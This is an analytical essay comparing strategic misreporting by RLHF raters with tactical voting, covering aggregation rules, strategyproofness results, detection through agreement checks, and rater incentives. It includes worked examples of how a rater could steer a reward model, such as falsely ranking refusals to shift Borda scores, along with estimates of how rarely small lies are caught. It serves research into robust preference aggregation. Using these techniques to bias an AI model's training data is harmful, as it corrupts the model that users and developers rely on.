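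No published study appears to cover strategic or adversarial raters under active selection in RLHF. Related research covers different problems. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) studies people who alter the features an algorithm receives, not people who give false labels. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019) keeps a person honest by giving them whichever option they chose in the last question, but a rater does not personally receive the response they pick.

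The closest evidence comes from voting. In an ordinary election, everyone choosing among the same candidates gets the same ballot, and no voter's answer changes what the next voter is asked. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Vote Elicitation* considers a procedure in which officials question voters one at a time and stop once the winner is certain. A question can then reveal how earlier people voted, which gives later voters an unfair advantage. Active selection could leak information in a similar way, since a rater who receives a pair can infer that the reward model's prediction for it is uncertain.

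In *Lie on the Fly* (2019), Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues tested a procedure of this kind on four real-world datasets. Officials repeatedly asked one voter to compare two candidates, then announced which candidates could still win. The simulated voters lied whenever they found a lie that might help them, could not hurt them and did not contradict their earlier answers. They rarely found one, and their lies had little effect on who won. Officials who avoided questions that gave voters such openings made lying rarer still, but had to ask more questions.

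Raters mostly judge unrelated prompts, so their earlier answers rule out fewer lies than a voter's do. They also usually are not told how the reward model is developing, although Anthropic's raters could get some idea by chatting with each week's new model.

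## How the gain from misreporting depends on a person's share and on the aggregation rule

In the rating example from Conitzer and colleagues, two raters report 6 out of 10, and a third, whose ideal is 3, moves the result one point closer to that ideal by reporting 0 instead of 3. The size of this gain depends on the rater's share of the pool and on the aggregation rule.

### Averaging

Suppose the rater has a share $s$ of the total weight and everyone else still reports 6. An honest 3 produces an average of $6-3s$, which is $3(1-s)$ above the ideal. A report of 0 produces $6-6s$. If the rater has no more than half the weight, this is still at least 3, so 0 is the best report and the gain is $3s$. With more than half the weight, a report of 0 would overshoot, but the rater can bring the average to exactly 3 by reporting $6-3/s$. The gain is then the whole distance that honesty would have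 left:

$$\text{gain} = \begin{cases} 3s & \text{if } s \le \tfrac12 \\ 3(1-s) & \text{if } s > \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

| Share | Honest average | Best report | Average after lying | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 5.99999997 | 0 | 5.99999994 | 0.00000003 |
| 1/40 | 5.925 | 0 | 5.85 | 0.075 |
| 1/10 | 5.7 | 0 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| 1/3 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 4.5 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3/4 | 3.75 | 2 | 3 | 0.75 |
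| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A rater gains most from misreporting when they hold half the weight. A sole rater gains nothing, because an honest report already gives them their ideal result. Influence keeps rising with weight, since a rater with share $s$ can move the average across a range of $10s$ points by choosing any report from 0 to 10. A rater with three quarters of the weight therefore has more influence than one with half, but gains only half as much by misreporting.

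A person with a share of 1 in 100 million still gains by misreporting, but only by three hundred-millionths of a point. Any drawback of lying, even the effort of thinking about it, would outweigh that gain, but not necessarily the 0.3 points gained by a rater with a tenth of the weight.

The gain also depends on how much room the scale leaves for exaggeration. A rater with a 10% share whose ideal is 5 can gain 0.5 points by reporting 0, which is more than the rater whose ideal is 3 can gain. A rater whose ideal is 0 can't exaggerate. Averaging therefore gives people with moderate views more reason to lie than people with extreme views.

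The same arithmetic applies to comparisons when the developer optimises gently enough for the trained model to reproduce the raters' split. Suppose a rater with a 10% share wants the model to answer directly 30% of the time, while the others choose the direct answer in 60% of comparisons. If the rater labels honestly, the model will answer directly 57% of the time, and the rater can lower that to 54% by never choosing the direct answer.

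When one rater exaggerates, others can respond by exaggerating too. If the two raters who want a 6 know that the third will report 0, each can report 9, which brings the average back to 6. The average would have been 5 if all three had been honest, so the third rater ends up worse off. But returning to an honest 3 while the others report 9 would raise the average to 7, so the third rater keeps reporting 0.

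### The median

Under a median, a rater with less than half the weight can't move the result away from 6 if everyone else reports 6. With more than half the weight, the rater's own report is the median, so honestly reporting 3 makes the result 3. The rater gains nothing by lying in either case.

A rater can still have influence under a median. If the others split evenly between 2 and 6, the remaining rater can set the median anywhere between them. Reporting 3, for example, makes the median 3.

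### Large electorates

When ratings are averaged, almost every rater can gain by lying, but the gain shrinks as the rater's share shrinks. In a large election with three or more candidates and a single winner, a successful lie can still change the whole outcome, but opportunities for one are rare.

*On Asymptotic Strategy-Proofness of Classical Social Choice Rules* (Slinko, 2000) shows that, of all the ways $n$ voters could rank the candidates, the proportion in which some voter could gain by lying falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$ under all the classical voting rules. Counting every combination of rankings equally amounts to assuming that voters pick their rankings independently and at random.

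However, real voters' preferences tend to be correlated. In *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances to Influence an Election*, Slinko instead treated every possible tally (the number of voters with each ranking) as equally likely. This makes lopsided results more common, and the proportion then falls as fast as $1/n$. The chance of a tie falls at the same two rates in the coin-flip model and in a forecast, respectively, because a single lie can change the winner only if two candidates have nearly equal scores.

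Slinko cites a calculation by Favardin and co-authors that, under the Borda rule with three candidates and a large number of voters $n$, the chance that at least one voter could gain by misreporting is about $25/(12n)$. With 100 million voters, that is 1 in 48 million, and the voter would need to know how everyone else had voted. For 40 voters, the formula gives about 5%, though it is only a rough guide for such a small group.

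A rater who supplies a tenth of the comparisons is more like a tenth of an electorate voting in unison than a single voter. Slinko proves that the chance that a coalition of $k$ out of $n$ voters can change the winner is at most a constant times $k/n$, the coalition's share. Hiring more raters therefore does not lower this limit for someone who keeps a 10% share. However, the limit is uninformative for a pool of 40 raters. Working through the proof for the Borda rule with three candidates gives a constant of about 9,700, so the limit is below 100% only if the coalition has less than 1/9,700 of the votes.

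Voters rarely know exactly how everyone else will vote. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2016) therefore assumes that a participant knows only how likely each kind of report is. It calls a rule strategyproof in the large if, for any such set of likelihoods, the expected gain from lying falls towards zero as the number of participants grows.

In a pay-as-bid auction, each winner pays their own bid, so bidding below one's true valuation can save money even among a million bidders. In a uniform-price auction, all winners pay the same market price, which a small bidder hardly affects. Of the two, only the uniform-price auction is strategyproof in the large. According to research that Azevedo and Budish review, bidders in uniform-price auctions bid only slightly below their true valuations, even with as few as 13 bidders.

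The Boston mechanism, a method for assigning school places, also fails the test. Parents who understand it put a less popular school near the top of their list, while others waste their top choices on schools their children are very unlikely to get into. This problem remains in a larger city, because parents only need to know which schools are popular to gain from misreporting their preferences.

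Azevedo and Budish classify auctions, school assignment and similar problems, but their definition also applies to averaging and majority voting. Both satisfy it trivially, because one report among very many has almost no effect on the outcome. A large crowd protects less against misreporting when a report determines what the reporter receives. For example, if a developer paid raters for agreeing with their colleagues, each rater would have an incentive to guess the popular answer, and hiring more raters would not remove that incentive.

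### How pooled comparisons can reward a lie

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) with pointing out that the Borda count implicit in standard RLHF can give raters a reason to misreport. A rater can help a favourite by falsely ranking its closest rival below another option.

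Suppose a language model, asked the question about mixing two medicines, can answer with a warning, answer without one, or refuse. All raters consider refusal the worst option. When comparing the two answers, they choose the plain one over the one with a warning 52% of the time. One rater, who has a 10% share, always prefers the answer with a warning. When comparing a refusal with the plain answer, this rater falsely reports that the refusal is better.

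| Response | Win rate if everyone is honest | Win rate after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with a warning | 74% | 74% |
| Plain answer | 76% | 71% |
| Refusal | 0% | 5% |

A response's win rate is how often raters choose it over one of the other two, if they see all three pairs equally often. The lie changes which of the two answers ranks first, even though it doesn't alter the direct comparison between them. If the developer fits a separate Bradley-Terry score to each response, the gap between their scores moves from 0.08 in favour of the plain answer to 0.11 in favour of the one with the warning. With $\beta = 10$ and a starting model that writes both answers equally often, the share of non-refusals that include the warning rises from 31% to 75%.

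With this 48–52 split, misreporting works for any rater on the losing side whose share is above 4%. One of WebGPT's top five raters, with a 10% share, could have succeeded alone. An InstructGPT contractor, with a 2.5% share if all contractors had equal shares, would have needed another rater to misreport too.

The lie becomes dangerous when both sides tell it. If the raters who prefer the plain answer also ranked refusal above the answer with a warning, refusal would win 50% of its comparisons. That is more than the answer with a warning (48%) and nearly as many as the plain answer (52%), even though every rater considers refusal the worst of the three.

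### The price of ruling out every lie

Kleine Buening and colleagues study how good a trained model can be if no rater ever has a reason to lie. They measure the model by the average value that the $k$ raters get from its behaviour. They call a method strategyproof if a rater who labels according to their true preferences always does at least as well, on average, as they would by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. They prove that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable value, which is 25% with four raters and 2.5% with 40.

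The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem with a single prompt. Each candidate becomes a possible response, and each voter becomes a rater who ranks the responses as the voter ranked the candidates. If a strategyproof RLHF method exists, choosing the response it favours gives a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, that rule must either always follow one fixed rater's preferences or only ever choose between two fixed responses.

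Both kinds of rule can make very bad choices. Suppose the method always obeys the first rater, who values one response at 1 and another at 0.99. The other $k - 1$ raters value the first response at 0 and the second at 1. The method picks the first response, which has a total value of 1, although the second has a total value of $k - 0.01$. The first rater hardly cares which response wins, but the method can't account for how much raters care without giving them a reason to exaggerate. A method that always chooses between the same two responses fails when everyone considers both nearly worthless.

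Using chance doesn't improve the worst case. Suppose each of $k$ raters has a different favourite, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, and everyone has the same second choice, worth 0.99. The second choice is worth $0.99k$ in total. But a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictators and rules limited to two fixed responses. Any dictator picks their own favourite, which is worth about 1 in total. When there are many possible compromises, the two-response rules are unlikely to include the one everyone ranks second.

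The bound gets worse as $k$ grows because each new rater adds to the value of the compromise but almost nothing to the value of the dictator's favourite. The theorem limits what a developer can guarantee without knowing anything about the raters' preferences. A larger pool doesn't necessarily train a worse model, because if most raters share similar preferences, even a dictator's choice suits nearly everyone.

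Developers can therefore avoid the bound by making assumptions about those preferences or about what the model can do, or by accepting that raters will have a small incentive to misreport.

### A median for reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues do both with a method based on the median. It has four steps:

1. Fit a separate reward model to each rater's comparisons, as a weighted sum of known features such as length or directness.
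2. Work out a range of plausible weights for each rater, given how many comparisons that rater made.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters. Because each rater's weights are uncertain, this gives a set of possible medians.
4. Train the model that scores best under the least favourable medians in that set.

Suppose three raters give directness weights of 2, 1 and −1. The median is 1, so the trained model should be direct. The third rater could exaggerate by reporting −100, which would make the average strongly negative but leave the median at 1.

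The argument holds only if the model can adjust each feature independently across its full range. Kleine Buening and colleagues call this the hyperrectangle assumption, after the box-shaped set of combinations it allows. Under this assumption, the best model sets each feature to the limit of its range in the direction of the median's sign, so the method in effect takes a separate majority vote on each feature. A rater who likes directness gains nothing by exaggerating how much they like it, and reporting that they dislike it can only make the result worse for them.

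Real features often constrain one another. An answer can't include five detailed warnings and stay very short, so a rater who wants brevity might gain by misreporting their view of warnings. The method also assumes that the developer knows which features matter to raters and that raters' preferences are weighted sums of those features.

Even under these assumptions, a small incentive to lie remains, because the developer estimates the weights from noisy comparisons. A rater who slightly prefers direct answers might produce labels that suggest the opposite, and could prevent this by choosing the direct answer more consistently than their true preference warrants. The possible gain is at most proportional to

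$$\kappa \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ the number of comparisons per rater, and $\delta$ the small probability that the guarantee fails. The factor $\kappa$ is larger when a rater's comparisons provide little evidence about some of the ways the model could behave. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each rater halves this limit. Hiring more raters barely changes it, because $k$ appears only inside a logarithm.

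The number of raters matters more for the quality of the trained model. If all $k$ raters are honest and each makes $n$ comparisons, the shortfall from the best achievable average value is at most the sum of two terms. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first is $\sqrt{d/k}$, which comes from using the median instead of the average. The second is $k\sqrt{d/n}$, which comes from estimation error and is multiplied by a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour. More comparisons per rater shrink the second term, while more raters shrink the first but increase the second. With a fixed total number of comparisons, quadrupling the number of raters halves the first term and multiplies the second by eight. The actual shortfall may be much smaller than this bound.

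The first term appears to need a further assumption. It relies on the median weight approaching the average weight as the pool grows, which happens if preferences are symmetric around the average. Suppose 60% of raters give directness a weight of 1 and 40% give it −4. However large the pool, the median stays near 1 and the average near −1, so the median method makes the model direct, while using the average would make it cautious. This example contradicts the proof's claim that the median and average converge for a broad class of distributions, since that class includes this one.

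### Random dictators and separate votes

A developer can remove the incentive to lie by using a random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one rater and the developer follows that person's reported preference. An honest report gets you your favourite if you are picked, and otherwise your report has no effect. According to *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014), random dictatorship is the only kind of strategyproof voting rule that never chooses a candidate whom every voter ranks below some other candidate.

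In the original rating example with three equal raters, the lottery produces a 3 one third of the time and a 6 two thirds of the time. On average, the result is 2 points from the first rater's ideal and 1 point from the others', the same distances as under an honest average, but the lottery never produces the compromise of 5. A rater with a 10% share also decides a tenth of the outcomes alone, and the other raters can't moderate that person's bad judgments.

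Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study this idea for models that choose between two options, such as two patients who need the same kidney. They show that a single model can reproduce the average effect of the lottery, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't need to run a separate model for every rater. The rule is strategyproof for any set of shares, provided the developer fixes them in advance and doesn't change them in response to raters' reports.

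Random dictatorship belongs to a larger family of strategyproof rules in which raters vote separately on every query the model will face. The developer can use a different voting rule for each query, as long as extra support for an option never makes the model less likely to choose it. Each rater reports only which option they prefer, so they can't gain by exaggerating how much they prefer it. These rules avoid the $1/k$ bound because they make separate two-way choices instead of picking one winner among many responses.

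Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof if the queries after release match those in training and raters always choose the option they prefer, with no noise. This seems to conflict with the example in which a rater gained by ranking a refusal above a plain answer, but the developer uses the scores differently in the two cases. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' setting, the model is still given the same pairs after release, so the lie makes it choose refusals over plain answers more often, which the rater dislikes. In the example, the developer trains the model to produce the highest-scoring response, and refusals still score so low that the lie does the rater almost no harm. Chatbots are closer to the example, since they write their own responses instead of choosing between two supplied ones.

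The gain from misreporting also depends on how noisy honest choices are. If an honest rater would choose their preferred option only 70% of the time, always choosing it gives that preference more weight in the trained model.

Separate votes can select the option with less total value when a few people care much more than everyone else. Suppose nine raters slightly prefer option A, by 1 unit each, and the tenth strongly prefers option B, by 20 units. B is better by 11 units in total, but a majority vote picks A, and a random dictatorship, which follows one rater drawn with equal probability, picks A 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the value lost under a random dictatorship has no upper limit in such cases.

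The random dictatorship's losses were much smaller in four sets of real human choices, about kidneys, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses (the last with 2,387 raters). It lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable value in each set because the extreme pattern of a weak majority and a strongly opposed minority didn't arise. On the language model responses, some people would still have been better off with a model that chose at random, but this was also true under ordinary RLHF. All these calculations treat people's fitted preferences as correct, so they don't show whether raters could manipulate the fitting. A chatbot developer would need that fitting because raters can't vote on every prompt a user might write.

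### Weights that reward accuracy

Another way to encourage honesty is to let raters' shares depend on how accurate they have been. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, apply this to questions with answers that the developer can check later, such as whether a road was congested at 5:30 pm. Each rater reports the probability that one response is right. The developer takes a weighted average of the reports, trains the model on it, and checks the facts afterwards. Each rater's weight then changes as follows:

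$$\text{new weight} = \text{old weight} \times (1 - \alpha \times \text{average squared error})$$

The error is the difference between the reported probability and the truth, which is 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly weights change. A rater who believes that a response is right with probability 60% has an expected squared error of 0.24 if they report 60%, 0.28 if they report 80%, and 0.40 if they report 100%. Reporting honestly gives the smallest expected squared error and therefore the largest expected weight.

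Small changes to the formula can remove this property. A common alternative multiplies the old weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{error}}$. With $\eta = 1$, the same rater does best by reporting about 68%. Hao and Duan also criticise methods that treat the true answer as unknown and estimate each rater's reliability from agreement with the others. Under these methods, a rater can gain weight by siding with the majority. This incentive should exist in a pool of any size, because a rater only needs to guess which answer is popular.

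Hao and Duan prove that their method eventually does almost as well, on average, as relying on the most accurate rater from the start. The median of the reports has no such guarantee, even if everyone is honest, because it gives accurate raters no extra weight. But the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With 40 raters and 100 rounds, it allows an average squared error up to 0.41 above the best rater's, while someone who always reports 50% has an error of only 0.25. The allowed gap falls below 0.25 after about 270 rounds, or five years if the developer updates the weights weekly. In practice, the method may do much better than this worst case.

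It also needs answers that somebody can check, and no traffic sensor can settle which of two replies is kinder.

Giving more weight to accurate raters can also bring back the incentive to misreport that averaging creates. Suppose one of 40 raters has an average squared error of 0.1 and the other 39 have 0.25. With the value of $\alpha$ that Hao and Duan recommend for 100 rounds, the accurate rater's share of the weight rises from 2.5% to about 30% by the end. In the rating example, this would raise the gain from one lie from 0.075 points to 0.9.

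Hao and Duan rule out this temptation by assuming that raters want only weight, or the pay that comes with it. Kleine Buening and colleagues, who discuss an earlier version of the method, argue that real strategic raters care about how the trained model behaves. Such a rater could build up a large share by reporting honestly on traffic for months, then lie about the one road where they want fewer cars.

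## Whether raters and voters have reason and opportunity to use their influence

Someone who could gain by misreporting may still have no good reason to do it. A lie takes some effort, may cost a rater their job, and helps only if the person cares about the outcome. As a rough rule, misreporting pays when

$$\Delta \times S > e + qF$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in the outcome that the lie causes, and $S$ is the person's stake, meaning how much a complete change would be worth to them. The extra effort of lying is $e$, the probability that somebody catches and punishes the lie is $q$, and the harm the punishment would do to the person is $F$.

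The left-hand side is close to what computer scientists call regret, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) defines as the most a person could gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay fixed. Finding that maximum requires knowing the other reports. Raters and voters have to guess them, so they decide based on the gain they expect, which is usually smaller.

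Suppose a rater with a 10% share could, by lying, raise the chance that cautious answers become a model's default by 5 percentage points. If that default is worth $100 to the rater, the expected gain from lying is $5. If the rater expects to earn another $10,000 from the job, and lying adds a 1% risk of dismissal, the expected penalty is $100. This rater should stay honest unless the default is worth more than $2,000 to them.

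In a British constituency where only the Conservative and the Liberal Democrat can win, a Green supporter who prefers the Liberal Democrat of the two has reason to switch. Eggers and Vivyan (2019), in *Who votes more strategically?*, put the chance of a tie between those two parties at about 8 in 100,000 in Oxford West and Abingdon in 2010. At those odds, switching is worth less than one cent to a voter who would pay $100 to have the Liberal Democrat win instead of the Conservative. It is still worthwhile because it takes no extra effort and carries no penalty. The rater has less reason than the voter to use their influence, even though it is over 600 times as large.

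### What each person has at stake

Voters live under the government they elect, and so do the people they care about. Their stake in a tactical vote depends on how they feel about the candidates who can win. According to the British Election Study's *The Liberal Democrats in 2024*, tactical voting comes more easily to people who strongly dislike one party and have little preference among the rest. Stopping that party matters much more to them than voting for their favourite.

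A rater may not know which model their comparisons will train, especially if they work for a data vendor that serves several developers. Even a rater who knows may never use the model. Developers pay raters to follow instructions, which can differ from the raters' own preferences. OpenAI asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when they labeled InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who honestly followed both sets of instructions could therefore choose different responses in the two settings.

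Some raters will have much larger stakes. A rater might hold strong political views, own a business that the model could recommend, or take money from someone who does. In a pool of 40, one such rater could judge a tenth of the comparisons. Many voters in an election have stakes just as large, but each has only one ballot. The largest stake in a rater pool therefore matters more than the typical one.

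### What each person knows

Voters know how officials will count the ballots, and they know roughly from polls who can win. In laboratory experiments from the 1990s, people were more likely to vote strategically if they could see polls or the results of earlier votes.

Even with good polls, the best vote can be hard to work out. In the Colne Valley constituency in 2010, the Conservative won, the Liberal Democrat came second and Labour finished just behind. By Eggers and Vivyan's calculations, a Labour supporter should have voted Liberal Democrat if they liked that party almost as much as Labour, but stayed with Labour if they disliked the Liberal Democrats almost as much as they disliked the Conservatives.

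Raters seldom see one another's ratings or know how the developer will combine them. Some lies require little of this knowledge, since a rater who wants a more cautious model can choose the cautious answer every time. Other lies are risky without it, such as falsely ranking a refusal above a plain answer in order to help an answer with a warning. That lie helps only if the plain answer and the answer with a warning are nearly tied and refusals have no chance of winning.

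A rater can use their own opinion as a rough guide to other people's. OpenAI divided InstructGPT's raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the remaining group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had learned from, so the raters evidently had similar preferences. But a rater couldn't infer from this whether colleagues were evenly split on a particular topic, which is when a lie is most likely to change the outcome.

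### Why occasional lies are hard to detect

With a secret ballot, nobody can link a vote to the person who cast it, and voting for a second choice breaks no rule, so voters face no penalty for voting tactically.

A developer can link every comparison to a rater's account, check it against other people's judgments, and stop giving that rater work. But honest people disagree so often that a single disagreement is little evidence of dishonesty. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its raters about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Anthropic measured this afterward and did not use it to select raters.

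High agreement isn't clear evidence of good work either. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a separate group of raters without giving them its screening test. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the raters who had passed the test.

Suppose a rater would normally agree with a colleague 72.6% of the time but reverses 5% of their choices. Each reversal turns an agreement into a disagreement or vice versa, so the agreement rate falls only to 70.3%. The table shows roughly how many of the rater's comparisons someone else would have to judge to distinguish this rater from an honest one, with a 5% chance of flagging an honest rater and a 5% chance of missing this one.

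| Agreement if honest | Choices reversed | Agreement after lying | Comparisons to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72.6% | 5% | 70.3% | 4,300 |
| 72.6% | 20% | 63.6% | 280 |
| 63% | 5% | 61.7% | 15,000 |
| 63% | 20% | 57.8% | 950 |

These numbers assume that the developer knows exactly how often this rater would agree with colleagues if honest. The real numbers would be higher, because honest raters differ in how often they agree.

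The lies are much easier to spot if the developer knows which topic to check. If the rater reverses every choice about medicines and no others, agreement on medicines drops from 72.6% to 27.4%, and the developer could detect the drop with about 11 checks on that topic. The checks would not show why agreement dropped, because a rater who honestly disagrees with colleagues about medical advice could produce the same record.

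### Checking and paying raters

Most work on monitoring raters concerns carelessness. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater as either considering a comparison properly or picking a response at random. The developer wants to estimate $\eta$, the fraction of comparisons that are considered properly.

One way to tell careful raters from careless ones is to have an expert judge some of the same comparisons. On three of the four public datasets that Liu and colleagues analysed, telling them apart with reasonable reliability took between 100 and 500 checks per rater. That range is optimistic because it assumes the expert knows how likely people are to prefer each response. The fourth dataset needed far fewer checks because its comparisons were mostly clear-cut. If a rater labels 1,000 comparisons a week, a weekly inspection could cover several hundred of them, and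 the company might as well have the experts do the labelling.

Liu and colleagues suggest showing raters some comparisons twice instead. Their model gives the following agreement rates:

$$\text{with an expert: } \frac{1+\bar{c}\,\eta}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{with oneself: } \frac{1+(1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ measures how closely the rater's preferences match the expert's, and $\delta$ allows for careful raters who change their minds. If a fully careful rater agrees with an expert 63% of the time, as in Anthropic's data, $\bar{c}$ is 0.26. A rater who answers a fifth of the comparisons at random would then agree with the expert 60.4% of the time. With $\delta = 0.1$, the careful rater repeats their own choice 95% of the time and the careless rater 86%. Telling the two apart with the same 5% error rates as before takes about 3,800 expert checks but only about 110 repeated comparisons.

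Repeated comparisons are a poor way to catch deliberate lies. A rater who always picks the cautious answer will give the same verdict both times and look very careful. Lies do lower a rater's agreement with an expert, but expert checks can't distinguish them from inattention. In this model, reversing 5% of choices lowers agreement exactly as much as answering 10% at random. Developers can also remove inconsistent raters or use influence estimates to flag suspicious labels, but neither method reveals a rater's motives.

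The same research compares two ways to pay raters when the company can measure quality only through such checks. One is a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, and the other is pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Both fall short of what the company could achieve by observing quality directly. If $n$ is the number of checks and $\mathcal{I}$ is the information from each one, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\mathcal{I}n\log n}$ for the fixed bonus and $1/(\mathcal{I}n)$ for the steadily rising pay. Once $n$ is large, quadrupling the checks cuts the first shortfall to a little under half and the second to a quarter.

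Pay that rises with the estimate of $\eta$ can also discourage lies if the company bases the estimate on expert checks. Suppose a rater earns $1,000 multiplied by the estimate. Reversing 5% of choices lowers the expected estimate by 0.1, so lying costs the rater about $100 on average, even if nobody suspects anything. If the company bases the estimate on repeated comparisons instead, a rater who repeats the same lies loses nothing.

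How people are paid also affects how carefully they work. Anthropic found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour, than on Mechanical Turk, where it paid by the task. The Mechanical Turk raters worked much faster and produced about 80% of the data.

### Acting together

Raters can be few enough to coordinate through a few messages. In the earlier example, an InstructGPT contractor with an equal share would have needed only one colleague to submit the same false ranking. OpenAI answered InstructGPT raters' questions in a shared chat room, and Anthropic invited its selected raters to a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

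Raters used these channels for ordinary purposes. Anthropic's raters, for example, told the company that one type of model responded more slowly, and it raised their pay to make up for it. Raters who wanted to plan a lie would be unlikely to do so in front of staff, but they could meet there and continue in private. A shared channel can also align raters who have no plan to lie. If a researcher answers one question about how to treat medical warnings, every rater who reads the answer may change their choices in the same direction.

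Voters need far more people than raters do, so they coordinate in public. Before the 2024 British election, pollsters found that 19% of voters intended to vote mainly to keep another party out, according to UK Election Analysis' *Tactical voting*. One centre-left campaign group published a list of 451 constituencies where it thought voters could defeat the Conservatives. Best for Britain's *2024 General Election Impact Report* reports 6.15 million hits on the group's tactical voting website and puts the number of tactical voters at around five million, or 17%. Best for Britain was campaigning for tactical voting, so it had an interest in a high figure.

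This coordination probably affected many seats. In *The Most Disproportionate UK Election*, Miori and Green (2025) found that left-leaning voters backed either Labour or the Liberal Democrats against the Conservatives where they thought the local race was close. The Liberal Democrats went from 11 seats to 72 while their share of the national vote rose only 0.7 percentage points. Labour doubled its seats while its share rose 1.6 points, though a split on the right and large gains in Scotland also contributed.

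Opponents can answer a public appeal to millions of voters with an appeal of their own, but they don't get that chance when two raters exchange private messages.

### How many people vote strategically

Counting insincere votes understates how many people think strategically, because a strategic voter whose favourite is a front-runner votes for that candidate, just as a sincere voter would. *Inferring Strategic Voting* (Kawai and Watanabe, 2013) estimates that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters in a Japanese general election were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% voted for someone other than their favourite.

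They inferred this by comparing similar towns in different electoral districts. If everyone voted sincerely, a liberal town in a conservative district should vote much like a liberal town in a liberal district. If many voters in the first town choose a centrist over the liberal candidate, it is probably because they think the liberal can't win in their district.

Even a small share of insincere votes can change who wins seats when margins are small. In a 2010 draft of the same paper, Kawai and Watanabe estimated that 2.4% to 5.5% of all votes were insincere and simulated an election without them. In the simulation, one party gained between 17 and 40 of 175 seats, and another lost between 20 and 45.

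Eggers and Vivyan measured strategic voting more directly, using surveys of 24,923 people from the British elections of 2005, 2010 and 2015. Respondents rated each party from 0 to 10 and reported how they had voted. The researchers combined these ratings with the chances of a tie in each local race to work out who would have gained by voting for a party other than their favorite.

About a third of the sample would have gained from voting insincerely. Of these, 38.7% cast the most useful insincere vote, compared with 3.5% of everyone else. Among the tenth of respondents with the most to gain, around half did. Party ratings are an imperfect measure of what people want from a local election, so some apparent mistakes may have been sensible votes for a popular local candidate. Still, the difference between those who would have gained and those who wouldn't is hard to explain unless many people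 were responding to their local situation.

Older and richer people responded more. The gap between the two rates was 38 points for people aged 60 or over and 28 for those under 30, and 40 points for people with high incomes and 33 for those with low incomes. A Canadian paper with the same title, *Who Votes More Strategically?*, also found more strategic voting among richer and better-educated people. Tactical voting therefore gives some groups slightly more influence than others, even though every ballot counts equally.

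### Why people vote tactically when a tie is so unlikely

A voter who is already at the polling station only has to compare the candidates. Suppose the chance of a tie between the two front-runners is 1 in 10 million, while the chance of a tie involving the voter's favourite is 1 in 10 billion. A vote for one of the front-runners is then a thousand times as likely to matter as a vote for the favourite, and the ratio would be the same if both chances were a million times smaller. Kawai and Watanabe's model is built so that multiplying all the tie probabilities by the same number never changes anyone's vote.

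This explanation works only if sincerity has no value of its own. Eggers and Vivyan allow for the possibility that it does. In their model, a person votes insincerely when

$$\tau > b + \varepsilon$$

where $\tau$ is the expected gain from the insincere vote, $b$ is the benefit of voting for one's favourite, such as the satisfaction of expressing a view or the hope of helping a small party grow, and $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which the voter underestimates $\tau$.

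The largest $\tau$ in the sample was about 0.0008 points on the 10-point scale. If voting for a favourite were worth even a thousandth of a point, a well-informed voter should never have voted tactically. Many people did, so some of them must get almost nothing from voting sincerely, overestimate their influence, count the benefits to other citizens, or not calculate at all. A rule such as "vote for the better of the two candidates who can win" leads to much the same choice without arithmetic.

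The surveys offer some support for several of these explanations. People were more responsive if they thought their vote could affect the result, if they correctly predicted the local winner, if a party had contacted them during the campaign, or if they agreed that votes for small parties are thrown away.

Raters could use rules of thumb too. A rater who dislikes refusals might mark down every refusal, even when it is the better answer, without estimating the effect on the model. Clicking the wrong response takes no more effort than clicking the right one. Voters act on far smaller gains than most raters could expect, so a small effect alone is unlikely to keep raters honest. Their instructions, their indifference to the outcome and the risk to their pay probably do more to prevent dishonest ratings.

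### Do raters deliberately steer models?

A suspicious record can have several causes, and only one of them is an attempt to steer the model.

| Behaviour | Same choice when the comparison is repeated | Agreement with colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often not | Low on most topics |
| Random answers to collect pay quickly | About half the time | About 50% on every topic |
| Copying a chatbot's verdicts | Usually | Possibly high |
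| Honest minority opinion | Usually | Low on some topics |
| Deliberate steering | Usually | Low on the targeted topics |

A rater who copies answers from a chatbot is cheating the developer but may not want to change the model. If several raters use the same chatbot, its biases affect more of the dataset, while each rater appears to agree well with the others.

Raters can also make innocent errors that consistently favor one kind of response. Anthropic's raters often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. The company had not expected them to check facts very thoroughly, and links make a response look well researched, but a suspicious developer could mistake this pattern for an attempt to promote particular sites. Liu and colleagues cite findings that over 20% of the labels in many preference datasets are noise, so a few deliberately false labels could easily go unnoticed.

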